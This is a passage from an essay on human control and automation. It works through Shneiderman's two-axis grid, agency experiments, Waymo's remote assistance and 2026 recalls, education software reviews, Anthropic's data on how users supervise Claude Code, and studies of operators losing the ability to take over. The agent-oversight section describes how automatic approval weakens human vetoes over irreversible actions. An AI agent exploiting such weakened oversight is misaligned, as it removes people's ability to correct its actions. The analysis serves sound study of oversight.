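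With each step up in automation, the ratings fell and the time estimates grew longer, and all of these differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01). The two measures were also negatively correlated within individuals, with an average correlation of −0.84. The time estimates, the indirect measure, were less dependable because automation did not significantly change them at the shortest delay.

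The most informative comparison is between the second and third conditions. In both, the computer chose the heading and the manoeuvre took effect only when the participant pressed the button. The third condition removed little more than the work of turning a scroll wheel, yet participants felt less responsible for causing the manoeuvre. Their sense of agency seems to have depended on how much they did as well as how much they could decide. The study had only thirteen participants and used a simple task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to pilots.

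People can also feel more in control when they actually have less control. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021), 60 people in two experiments of 30 used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. Without their knowledge, the computer reduced their errors by a set percentage. With a 33% reduction, people felt more in control than when they did everything themselves. Their ratings did not differ significantly from manual control at 66%, 80%, 85% and 90%, and fell below it only at 95% and above.

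The hidden help doesn't fully explain the result, because Ueda and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people felt more in control even when they knew about the assistance. In the joystick task, people kept moving their hands and saw good results, for which they seem to have credited themselves. A designer who relied on user ratings could therefore make a product feel more controllable by improving its performance, without giving users any more control.

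### Being held responsible

According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer is morally responsible for reducing a risk exactly when the first three conditions hold. Responsibility in this sense depends on control, but an employer can still hold a person responsible for a system without giving them any power over it.

People in that position seem to notice it. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on drone oversight, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between their own actions and a crash. Accountability can even discourage people from using their control. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report each time they override a system may let some bad outputs through to avoid justifying themselves.

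### An approver, a driver and a passenger

An employee who must approve each payment that a computer proposes is working at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's list, and formally has a veto. If the employee approves every payment, the record of clicks can't show whether the employee could really refuse one. The employee may have checked each proposal and found it good. A person can be able to intervene without ever having had a reason to, just as a driver who never cancels cruise control could do so at any time.

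But the employee may also lack the information to judge the payments, or have only two seconds for each. Or they may have stopped checking after months without an error, which is a common response to reliable machines. In these cases the employee has causal power but lacks epistemic access or self-control. If the payments go out whatever the employee clicks, they lack causal power too. One way to test the employee's control is to include some plainly wrong proposals and see whether they reject them. Even with a working button, someone who approves those as well has very little control.

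Shneiderman's paper lists anti-lock brakes both among the devices that leave no time for human control and among the examples of high control with high automation. These classifications can both be right because regulating brake pressure and driving the car are separate tasks. When a wheel is about to lock, the system releases and reapplies the brake many times a second, and the driver can't control this. But it gives the driver more control of the car, because locked wheels can't steer. With the wheels still turning, the driver can steer around an obstacle while braking hard, and still decides when to brake and when to let go.

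An elevator passenger has few choices, but they are enough to specify the goal of getting to a particular floor, and the elevator reliably carries it out. By the standard in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, the passenger has a high degree of control over getting to that floor, despite having almost no control over the process. This supports Shneiderman's placement of the elevator.

The door-close button is harder to classify. CBS News' *'Door Close' Buttons On Most Elevators Don't Actually Work* reports that the head of the American elevator trade association, Karen Penafiel, said riders could not make the doors close any faster, and links the button to an "illusion of control". In ABC7 News' *Does the elevator "close door" button really work?* (2018), Penafiel denied that it is a placebo. She explained that disability rules require the doors to stay open for a minimum time, and that the button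 works after that. If so, the button is a pseudo-option for the first few seconds and a real option afterwards, and a passenger can't easily tell which. The wait also takes control from one passenger to benefit another, who may need the extra seconds to get a wheelchair through the doors.

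## How to place a system on the grid

Shneiderman gives no method for placing a system on the grid. The puzzles over mousetraps, anti-lock brakes and elevators arise mostly because he leaves something unstated, such as where the task begins or whose control he means. A workable procedure makes the rater write these things down:

1. Choose one function and the setting it runs in, such as keeping a car in its lane on a dry freeway.
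2. Name the person whose control the rating describes.
3. Rate each axis by its components, which are the machine's share of the sensing, deciding and acting, and the person's power to set the goal, steer, understand, stop and undo.
4. State the evidence for each rating.
5. Repeat the ratings for conditions in which the function is likely to fail.

The fourth step matters because different kinds of evidence support different claims. A manual shows what control the designers meant people to have. Usage records show which controls people used, but not which others they could have used. To find out whether people can take over in an emergency, someone has to test them in one, usually in a simulator.

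Failure conditions need their own ratings because a failure can move a system on both axes at once. When an autopilot disconnects in a storm, the automation drops to almost nothing and the pilot suddenly has full authority, perhaps with little idea of what the aircraft is doing. A rating made in calm conditions doesn't reflect this change, so most functions end up as several points on the grid.

The procedure doesn't define where "high" begins, so comparisons are easier to defend than absolute ratings. Two people who disagree about whether a pain pump gives the patient "high" control can still agree that the pump's trigger gives the patient more control over timing than a drip bag does.

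### Why the unit is a function

A product is usually too large a unit to rate. In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, Liu and Liu (2026) propose five levels of autonomy for AI systems that help clinicians make decisions. They assign a level to a specific task and action, within the workflow where a hospital uses the system.

| Level | Name | What the software may do |
|---|---|---|
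| A0 | Informational support | Supply information |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommend a course of action |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepare an order, which goes out once a person authorises that case |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Act within limits, without authorisation for each case |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manage care by itself and adapt as it goes |

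A hypothetical program for managing high blood pressure might suggest a diagnosis (A1), draft a prescription for a doctor to sign (A2) and send appointment reminders by itself (A3), so no single level describes the whole program. An action's level also depends on the workflow. If the hospital decides that small dose changes no longer need a signature, that action moves from A2 to A3 even though nobody has changed the software.

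Liu and Liu base the level mainly on who has the authority to carry out an action and whether a person must authorise each case. They describe other features separately, including how strongly the software influences the decision and how far ahead its actions reach. At A2 the authorisation must be explicit and informed, so a doctor who signs everything without reading it would not meet this condition. They also say that greater autonomy is optional and that A1 or A2 may remain the right choice.

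The scheme still has only one dimension. Moving from A2 to A3 removes a person's decision but adds very little to the machine's work, since the program had already written the order and now only has to send it. On the grid, the action would move far down and slightly to the right. A rater can therefore keep Liu and Liu's unit but place it on the grid instead of their scale.

*Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, also warns against a single label. It recommends reporting what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the workflow can run without input, and who sets goals, approves risky actions and can override the system. But it also sorts systems into four classes, from low to high, on a spectrum where human involvement falls as robotic autonomy rises. Even writers who want to separate human control from automation can easily end up treating them as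 one dimension.

Rating each function separately misses how functions affect one another. A lane-keeping feature may leave the driver with full authority over the brakes but make them slower to notice the need to brake. Raters can partly correct for this by describing the conditions fully, for example by rating the braking function "with lane keeping on".

### A supervised car and a driverless taxi

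Suppose the function is driving along a city street, first in ordinary traffic and then when a police officer closes the road and directs cars with hand signals. One car has a Level 2 feature that steers and controls speed while a driver supervises. The other is a driverless taxi, like Waymo's.

Waymo's cars can ask a person for help when they encounter something they cannot interpret. The person may propose a path, but according to Waymo (2024), the car evaluates the proposal and "independently remains in control of driving". It may stop if that seems safer, and if it can't get going again, a roadside crew may have to collect it. In an account of outside audits of its safety programmes, Waymo (2025) repeats that the car is in control at all times.

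As of February 2026, Waymo (2026) had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, so they clearly do not watch each car continuously. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that staff could move a stopped car in rare circumstances, but that Waymo told Congress they had never done so on US roads.

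The ratings below are illustrative. They come from these published descriptions and the ordinary design of a Level 2 car, and nobody has measured them.

| System and condition | Person rated | Automation | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance, ordinary traffic | Driver | Medium: the car steers and sets its speed, and the driver also watches the road | High: the driver can steer, brake or switch the feature off at once |
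| Driver assistance, officer closes the road | Attentive driver | Low: the driver takes over | High |
| Driver assistance, officer closes the road | Driver who has stopped watching | Medium | Low: the controls work, but the driver doesn't know to use them |
| Driverless taxi, ordinary traffic | Passenger | High | Low: the passenger picks the destination and has almost no say in the driving |
| Driverless taxi, officer closes the road | Remote assistant | High | Low to medium: the assistant can advise, and the car can refuse |
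| Driverless taxi, officer closes the road | Police officer | High | Depends on whether the car understands the signal |

The same Level 2 car rates high on human control if the driver is paying attention and low if not, a problem that a 2016 Tesla crash made widely known. Designers can't assume that drivers will pay attention, so they should base the rating on evidence of how drivers behave after months of using the feature.

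Events in 2026 tested the last row. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco on 5 November, and that another tried to pass police cars holding back traffic the next day. On 30 November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) attributes this to two faults: the cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. An officer in the road is supposed to have complete authority over traffic, but the officer's control over these cars depended on whether their software read the hand signals correctly.

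In an earlier emergency, advice from a distance wasn't enough. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), a Waymo car was in the way during the response to a shooting, and a local police officer got in and drove it clear. Some of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines, 8,500 miles away. The officer had a great deal of control, but only after reaching the car and taking the driver's seat.

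Waymo's arrangement is one of several. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that Zoox uses a similar model, while the Chinese services Baidu Apollo Go and WeRide let remote staff drive the car. A remote worker who can drive the car would get a much higher rating for steering. Remote driving isn't necessarily safer, because someone driving by video depends on the connection and sees less than a person in the car. Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned seven American companies and found a "patchwork of safety practices", so a rating for one company's taxis can't be applied to the whole industry. The office also argues that remote assistance needs much stricter safeguards when nobody is at the wheel than when the car has a human backup.

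### Shneiderman's cars of 1980, 2020 and 2040

Shneiderman drew a version of the grid for cars. In it, the cars of 1980 have modest automation and high human control, while the self-driving cars of 2020 have high automation but "inadequate" human control. His goal for 2040 is cars that are high on both axes.

The car with driver assistance belongs to the right of the 1980 car, and at about the same height if the driver is attentive. The driverless taxi belongs near the self-driving cars of 2020, although it can do far more than they could. Waymo was still making more than half a million passenger trips a week on surface streets in November 2026, according to Popa. Its cars have moved along the automation axis without a matching increase in what a passenger or remote assistant can do.

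"Inadequate" is an odd word for a position on an axis, because it compares the amount of control with the amount the task needs. A driver has even less control over an airbag, but people don't call that inadequate. Shneiderman lists construction zones and police directions as special cases, and he seems to have judged that driving in 2020 still needed human help with them. The recall six years later supports him on both.

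Waymo's remote assistance only partly resembles the regional control centres that Shneiderman expects eventually to supervise cars. Changing Lanes compares Waymo's assistants to air traffic controllers, and Shneiderman uses the same comparison for his centres. But a pilot normally has to follow a controller's instruction, while a Waymo car can reject an assistant's. Shneiderman's centres would also act without waiting for a car to ask.

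Human control over where Waymo's driverless taxis could drive was high in November, although the people with the most control worked outside the cars. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the taxis from every freeway in the state from 11 November, until Waymo shows that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all five of the operating areas, out of 13, where it had offered it (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*).

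But the regulator's power worked over days. Its order came six days after the cars entered the closure, too late to help anyone working there. The order was also the second attempt to deal with the problem. Waymo had stopped freeway rides in May after similar incidents, recalled 3,871 vehicles and resumed the rides in late July. A rater who counted the regulator's power as control over the driving would be mixing two functions with very different time limits.

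### Sorting 108 education systems

Researchers have also used the grid to classify many systems at once. In *Human-Centred Learning Analytics and AI in Education*, Alfredo, Echeverria and colleagues (2023) reviewed software that analyses data about learners or uses AI to teach them. They searched four databases for work published between January 2012 and November 2023. They kept 108 of the 1,167 distinct articles they found and assigned the system in each to a quadrant, using written definitions adapted from Shneiderman.

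They define human control as a range from receiving and understanding information, at the low end, to making informed decisions and acting on them. They rate automation by how complex the system is and how many of the four stages it covers, from acquiring information to carrying out an action. This rating mixes the machine's sophistication with its share of the work.

The counts below come from the list of papers in their appendix. Their published percentages differ by less than one percentage point from those calculated from these counts, apparently because they added rounded figures.

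| Human control | Automation | Papers | Typical system |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 51 | Classroom software whose recommendations a teacher can accept or reject |
| High | Low | 34 | A dashboard that users set up by hand to explore data |
| Low | Low | 12 | A fixed report that students can read but not change |
| Low | High | 11 | A program that scores essays automatically |

In 85 of the 108 papers, or 79%, the system rated high on human control. Alfredo and colleagues conclude that most of the human-centred systems they reviewed already give users a good deal of control. The figure is weak evidence about education software in general, because Alfredo and colleagues left out studies that had not involved teachers, students or other interested people. Developers who consult users are probably more likely to give them control, or at least to write about it.

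The review shows that the grid can separate systems that a single scale would put together. Among the high-automation systems, 51 had high human control and 11 had low. ZoomSense, which analyses online group meetings, moved from low to high control after its developers added a dashboard that teachers could query, while its automation stayed high.

A new dashboard gives teachers more control, but the students whose meetings the tool monitors get no further say. In a study of students monitored this way, half felt more motivated, but half felt intense pressure and discomfort. Alfredo and colleagues notice a similar issue with tutoring software, which often selects problems for students while teachers decide how to respond to the results. They suspect that teachers have more of the control than students do, and recommend that designers state clearly who the end user is.

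Some of their placements are hard to reconcile with their own descriptions. They put a classroom robot among the systems with high automation and low human control because it would run by itself in real lessons. Elsewhere they use the same study as an example of researchers secretly operating a robot by hand while students had "full control of the interaction". The first description could fit the intended product and the second the prototype, but the two belong at opposite corners of the grid. They also describe a handmade prototype dashboard as low on both axes, while the appendix lists the paper about it as high on both.

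### More automatic approval and more interruptions

The education review rates designs, but records of use can show what people do with the control a design gives them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has such records for Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. An agent here is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch on full automatic approval. They can also interrupt it while it works.

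People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people oversee the agent. New users check each step before the agent takes it and can refuse it then, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and interrupt when something goes wrong.

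This is plausible, but there are other explanations, several of which Anthropic gives. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a default they never liked. The figures on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may also have favoured automatic approval from the start.

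Users who turn on automatic approval give up one kind of control, the veto before each action. They can still set the goal, stop or redirect the agent, and turn approvals back on at any time. In software, they can often catch or undo mistakes too, because they can test code before releasing it and restore an earlier version. Anthropic notes that this makes software unusually easy to supervise.

When an action can't be reversed, such as sending an email to a customer, the ability to veto it in advance matters most, because an interruption may come too late. Irreversible actions seem to be rare. They appeared to make up only 0.8% of a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. But a user who approves everything automatically has less control over these actions than one who checks them.

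So experienced users exchange one kind of control for another, which leaves them worse off when an action is irreversible. The interruption rate suggests that many of them are still watching, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes they catch. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but in 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

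Total human intervention may have fallen. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session dropped from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions could mean that the agent needed less help or that its users had become less careful. The doubled success rate makes the first explanation more likely, though an agent can succeed at a task and still cause unwanted side effects.

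Claude Code sits at one point on the grid with approvals on and at another with approvals off. Anthropic similarly calls autonomy "not a fixed property of a model or system", since it also depends on the user and the product's design. A placement should therefore record the settings, and preferably how often people choose them.

### When raters disagree

Even a familiar function can get conflicting ratings. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* rates a word processor with a spell checker low on both automation and control, but Shneiderman describes spell checking as a task that designers have carefully arranged to "preserve user control".

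A spell checker's automation rating depends on which function is being rated. If the function is writing a letter, automation is low because the software does a tiny share of the work. If the function is finding misspelled words, automation is high because the software does nearly all of the searching. The writer's control is high in both cases. The writer decides almost everything in the letter and can accept a suggestion, ignore it, add a word to the dictionary or switch the checker off. Shneiderman is right about this version of the tool. A version that changes words during typing without the writer's approval would rate lower on control, particularly if the writer doesn't notice the change or can't easily undo it.

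Careful definitions may reduce disagreement, but only a test can show how much remains. Two people would rate the same systems independently, and a statistician would compare the results, usually with Cohen's kappa. This measure corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters for the grid because raters who favour one quadrant will often agree by chance. If two people assigned quadrants at random, but in the proportions that Alfredo and colleagues found, they would agree on about 34% of papers. Raters who agreed on 80% would therefore have a kappa of about 0.69.

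Alfredo and colleagues report kappa for decisions about which articles to include, but not for placements in the quadrants. Pairs of researchers reached values of 0.74 to 0.88 on titles and abstracts, and 0.67 and 0.71 on full texts. These values don't show that researchers would agree on the placements, which require a harder judgment than whether a paper describes an education system. Liu and Liu say that independent researchers still have to evaluate whether people agree on their clinical levels.

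Using an AI model as the rater makes it practical to rate far more cases, but its ratings still need to be checked. Anthropic had Claude judge whether a person was involved in each action in a large sample, then compared some of its judgments with human ones. Claude was nearly always correct when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimate that 73% of actions had a human in the loop as an upper bound. These errors don't cancel out in a large sample, because they all make the agents look more closely supervised than they are.

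## Whether the two axes are independent

If human control always fell as automation rose, the grid would not be useful, even if raters agreed perfectly. Every system would lie on one diagonal, from the piano at the upper left to the airbag at the lower right, and one number would describe each system as well as two. Shneiderman thinks human control doesn't have to fall as automation rises, and writes of "the decoupling of these concepts". Decoupling could mean several things, and his examples support some of them much better than others.

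### The argument by premises

The argument against the single scale has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If the single scale is a general law, then people always have less control over the more automated of any two systems.
2. Some highly automated systems give people more control than some less automated ones do.
3. So the single scale is not a general law.

A phone camera is more automated than a disposable film camera and also gives its owner more control, so more automation does not always mean less human control. The disposable camera has a fixed focus and aperture, so it automates almost nothing, and its owner can do little except point it and press the button. The phone does far more of the work, and its owner can also move the focus, apply a filter and brighten the picture afterwards.

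The argument is valid, but a law that more automation always means less human control is easy to refute because it allows no exceptions. Someone who favors the single scale could drop "always" and still hold that more automation usually means less control, or that automating a particular job takes control away from the people who do it. Separating three claims that "independent" might express helps to answer these objections.

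| Kind of independence | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Automation and human control are different things | A definition of one that settles the other |
| Free variation | Real systems come in every combination of the two | Combinations that nobody can build, or a strong correlation |
| Causal | Automating more of a task leaves people's control unchanged | A rise or fall in control when automation increases |

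Two dimensions of autonomy can be distinct without being independent. The same is true of height and weight. Doctors record both, and some patients are tall and light or short and heavy. But taller people tend to weigh more, and a child who grows taller nearly always gets heavier.

### How freely real systems vary

Conceptual independence is the easiest kind to establish. If automation is the machine's share of the sensing, deciding and acting, then we can rate a system's automation without knowing who can set its goal or interfere. The two cameras show that this distinction is useful.

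Shneiderman's examples only partly support the idea that the two axes vary independently. He has examples in every quadrant, so designers can achieve each combination of human control and computer automation for at least one task, but not for every task. A driver can't control an airbag in the fraction of a second it takes to inflate, and a piano that plays itself no longer offers what pianists want from a piano. The pain pump is the only product for which Shneiderman describes a design in all four quadrants.

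Some combinations may also be much more common than others. In the education software that Alfredo and colleagues sorted, 51 of the 62 systems with high automation (82%) had high human control, compared with 34 of the 46 systems with low automation (74%). If autonomy were a single scale, we would expect the reverse, although the gap is small enough to be due to chance (chi-squared test, p ≈ 0.3). But because the review favoured projects that consulted their users, it could have missed many systems with high automation and low control, and so hidden a real trade-off.

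In workplaces, however, Niehaus and colleagues found that high automation usually goes with less freedom for workers. Part of their explanation is that systems which learn and adapt are often opaque, so a worker may be unable to tell how the machine reached a decision or how to resist it. A designer could reduce this opacity without taking any work away from the machine. So the correlation may partly reflect poor design, and it doesn't show that the trade-off is unavoidable.

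### Control over the result and control over the process

One objection to Premise 2 is that the camera and the elevator give people control over the result, but the machine now controls the process. In early elevators, an operator worked the car with a lever and had to stop it level with each floor, while passengers told the operator where they wanted to go. Today's passengers press a button instead. They have about as much control over the destination as before, but nobody in the car controls how it moves. Shneiderman similarly says that users of home appliances choose their settings and then "turn control over to sensors and timers". If control over the process counts, the single scale seems to be right about these machines.

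The natural reply is that users have the control they want. Shneiderman writes that people who use elevators, cameras and appliances appreciate the automation but still see themselves as operating the device, because it lets them accomplish their goals. Sadeghian and Hassenzahl (2023), in *On Autonomy and Meaning in Human-Automation Interaction*, quote support for this reply from the computer scientist Pattie Maes, Shneiderman's opponent in a debate. Maes said that she wouldn't fix her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing so, and that she wanted someone else to do it. People like Maes lose nothing they care about when a machine takes over a process.

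This reply works for elevators, but it is nearly true by definition. If "high control" means as much control as the user wants, then a machine that takes over everything the user finds dull will always get a high rating. Users also want different things, and people who enjoy driving do it in large part for the process itself. Sadeghian and Hassenzahl cite a study in which drivers found adaptive cruise control supportive but found driving less meaningful with it on.

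A fairer test is to compare the same kind of control before and after automation. The elevator fails this test because the machine now controls the car's motion as the operator once did, except when firefighters or moving crews use the override. The phone camera does better, since its user can still turn the flash on or off by hand and choose where to focus. The best example is the surgical robot, which Shneiderman mentions only in passing. It lets a surgeon make more precise incisions in hard-to-reach organs, so the automation increases the surgeon's control over the process itself. Premise 2 is therefore true, though fewer of Shneiderman's examples support it than he suggests.

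Control over the process also matters to people who normally don't want it, because they may need it when the machine fails. For example, an elevator passenger can choose any floor, but can't get the elevator moving again if it stops between floors.

### Bainbridge's ironies

A designer can automate more of a task and leave every switch and override in place, so that people are formally able to intervene as before. But they may have become worse at intervening. If so, automation has reduced their control even though they have the same authority.

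In the classic account of this problem, *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operators instead of eliminating them. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates two of the ironies. Designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator to do the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, often without adequate support. A company that installs an automatic system because it is cheaper or more reliable than the operator then asks the operator to check that the system is working properly.

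Taking over is hard because a good decision depends on knowing what the process has been doing, which takes time to learn. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its behaviour. Someone who suddenly takes over from an automatic system gets no such preparation and must act on very little information.

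Watching for trouble is hard too. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog post about Bainbridge's paper, quotes a passage on this and applies it to people who are meant to take over from a self-driving car. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the basic monitoring, but then a person or another alarm has to detect when the first one stops working.

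### Eighteen experiments on automation and its failures

The more a task is automated, the better people and machine perform together while the machine works, and the worse people cope when it fails. Bainbridge's argument would predict this pattern, which researchers call the lumberjack effect because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. To compare tasks, researchers use the degree of automation, a measure that combines how much the machine does with how far its work extends, from gathering information to acting.

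Linda Onnasch and three colleagues tested the effect in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. The results showed the predicted trade-off, according to *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a later paper by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues that shares three of the meta-analysis's four authors.

Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the team used rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by each outcome, treating conditions as tied if the outcome did not differ significantly. They calculated Kendall's tau (τ), which is +1 if two rankings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

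| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ | Effect of more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | Better |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 | Worse |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 | Lower, but not quite significant |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Lower, and only just significant |

The gain in normal performance is the clearest of these results. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five of the experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. The method also measures only how consistent the direction of an effect is, so a τ of −0.34 could accompany a small loss of performance or a disastrous one.

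The trade-off was sharpest when automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the average τ was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Only two of the six tested people after a failure, so the second average is weaker evidence than it appears. A plausible explanation for the decline is that people who choose each action themselves have to keep track of the situation, which helps them if they suddenly have to do everything by hand. Onnasch's team recommended keeping people involved in deciding and acting wherever it matters that they can take over. They found no medium degree of automation that improved normal performance without worsening performance after a failure.

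Participants in these experiments had the authority to take over throughout, but automation made them less able to use it well. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, they kept their causal power but probably lost some epistemic access.

### A test in simulated air traffic control

A more recent experiment by Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, found a smaller drop in performance. In it, 204 undergraduates managed simulated air traffic. Their main job was to prevent conflicts, in which two aircraft would come within both 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other.

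Half the students had software that highlighted pairs of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude. They had to work out which pairs would conflict and then resolve those conflicts. The other half had software that resolved conflicts itself by telling one of the aircraft to climb 1,000 feet. Each student worked through three half-hour scenarios containing 30 conflicts in total. Both versions of the software handled 24 of these correctly and missed the same six, which the students had to find and resolve without help.

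Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer, on average, to resolve the conflicts that the software missed, a moderate difference (d = 0.46 standard deviations). But the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of these conflicts they resolved. The students with less automation also intervened more often when two aircraft would have passed safely.

A 12-second delay would hardly matter to someone reviewing an algorithm's investment advice, but it could be critical in a moving car. So the same delay can reduce human control a lot or very little, depending on the task.

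The experiment doesn't show why the students were slower, because Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness. Some of their other results count against the simplest explanation, that automation leaves people with too little to do. When a student's workload was one point above their own average on a ten-point scale, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict. Automation that reduces workload could therefore help people take over in some situations. Students were also more likely to catch a missed conflict when they trusted the software more than usual, so greater trust did not make them careless, perhaps because they had learned when to expect its mistakes.

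The software also missed one conflict in five, a far higher failure rate than a safety-critical system would have at work, and this gave people a good reason to stay alert. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) notes that people who work with extremely reliable systems tend to underestimate the chance of an error. The delay could therefore be longer in practice, although trained controllers might cope better than students.

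### The dispute over professional operators

Students were the participants in 14 of the 18 pooled experiments, and critics doubt that the results apply to experts. The most persistent critics are Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they listed the four experiments without student participants, added one of their own, and saw little evidence of a trade-off. But four of these five experiments have no entry for manual performance after a failure, which weakens their case. In the fifth, which tested air traffic controllers, the degree of automation made no difference to that performance.

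Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, present four studies that used simulators of nuclear plants.

| Study | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Compared scenarios with more and less automation | Ambiguous results |
| 2002, in France | Automated the steps of operating procedures to different degrees | More efficient normal work; no effect on awareness, workload or handling of failures |
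| 2002, in Norway | Did the same with four degrees of automation | Higher situation awareness; no effect on workload or handling of failures |
| 2009 | Let automation bring a reactor from cold to 50% power | No sign of the expected harm, after experts examined 17 suspicious events |

These studies have limits. The participants in France were mostly engineers, who worked alone and didn't have to use the automated procedures. The 2009 study examined only high automation, so it can't show what less automation would have done.

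The 1998 study raises a problem for Shneiderman's horizontal axis as much as for the single scale. The researchers tried to confirm how automated each scenario was by measuring how often, and for how long, devices such as interlocks and controllers were active. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any ranking of the scenarios. They concluded that the level of automation in a real plant may not be separable from the work itself. If so, nobody can test whether human control falls as automation rises in such a plant, because there is no way to tell how far automation has risen.

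The dispute came to centre on the Norwegian experiment. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported that licensed crews became more aware of the situation as automation increased, which contradicts the lumberjack effect.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. Their strongest objection is that the automation never failed. The crews had to deal with a stuck valve in the plant's pressure relief system, but the software that helped them with their procedures kept working. Software that helps people manage faults might well improve their performance when the software itself works.

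They also questioned the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators which readings were important. Someone can know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment had no measure of performance in normal conditions to compare with performance after a failure. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a real difference.

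Finally, they thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given too little weight to the operators' own reports. Operators rated themselves as more out of the loop when the procedures were more automated, a statistically reliable result that fits the lumberjack effect. These reports deserve some weight, because experienced operators can notice that they are losing track before it shows up in their performance.

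Jamieson and Skraaning had anticipated some of these criticisms. They answered that similar methods had detected expected effects in other experiments at the same laboratory, and that their measure of awareness had responded to changes in the scenario. These results make it less likely that their methods were too crude, but they don't address the objection about the valve.

Skraaning and Jamieson took up that problem later in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which argues that researchers define automation failure too narrowly or too broadly, and discusses three aviation incidents that the narrow definition leaves out. The paper has a point, since automation can do exactly what its designers intended and still cause an accident if a sensor gives it a false reading. But the Norwegian crews didn't face that kind of failure either, because the software wasn't misleading them.

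Wickens and colleagues regard the effect on professionals as an open question, which seems right. The results from students are good evidence that automation can weaken people's ability to take over, but nobody knows how much of this loss training removes. The nuclear studies give a reason not to assume that professionals are affected to the same degree as students, but they don't show that professionals are unaffected.

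### The objection that people are poor monitors

Sadeghian and Hassenzahl make a broader objection to the grid, which is that Shneiderman relies heavily on supervisory control. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs their help, because they get bored, tired and distracted, and lose their skills. In a highly automated car, for example, a driver may have only a few seconds to look up, understand the traffic and respond correctly. If the objection is correct, many systems at the upper right of the grid give people control that they can't use when it matters.

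There is a good deal of evidence that monitoring is difficult. Gouraud and colleagues cite an analysis of aviation incidents in which investigators suspected overreliance on automation. Vigilance had probably lapsed in 77% of them, though a high figure is to be expected among incidents selected this way. In another study they describe, pilots' minds wandered more in a simulator when automation was higher and they had nothing to do. The automation had freed them to plan the rest of the flight, but they tended to think about unrelated things.

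An older experiment suggests that the amount of automation is only part of the cause. Participants detected more than 70% of engine faults when they watched the engines themselves. They did much worse when automation watched the engines and they had two other tasks. But when supervising the automation was their only task, the decline disappeared. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, similarly reports that drivers become less aware of the situation if they turn to other tasks. A highly automated car lets them do this, whereas adaptive cruise control still requires them to watch the road.

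Automation seems to reduce control partly by freeing attention that people then direct elsewhere. A designer can influence this, but taking away other tasks doesn't fully solve the problem, as the bored pilots show.

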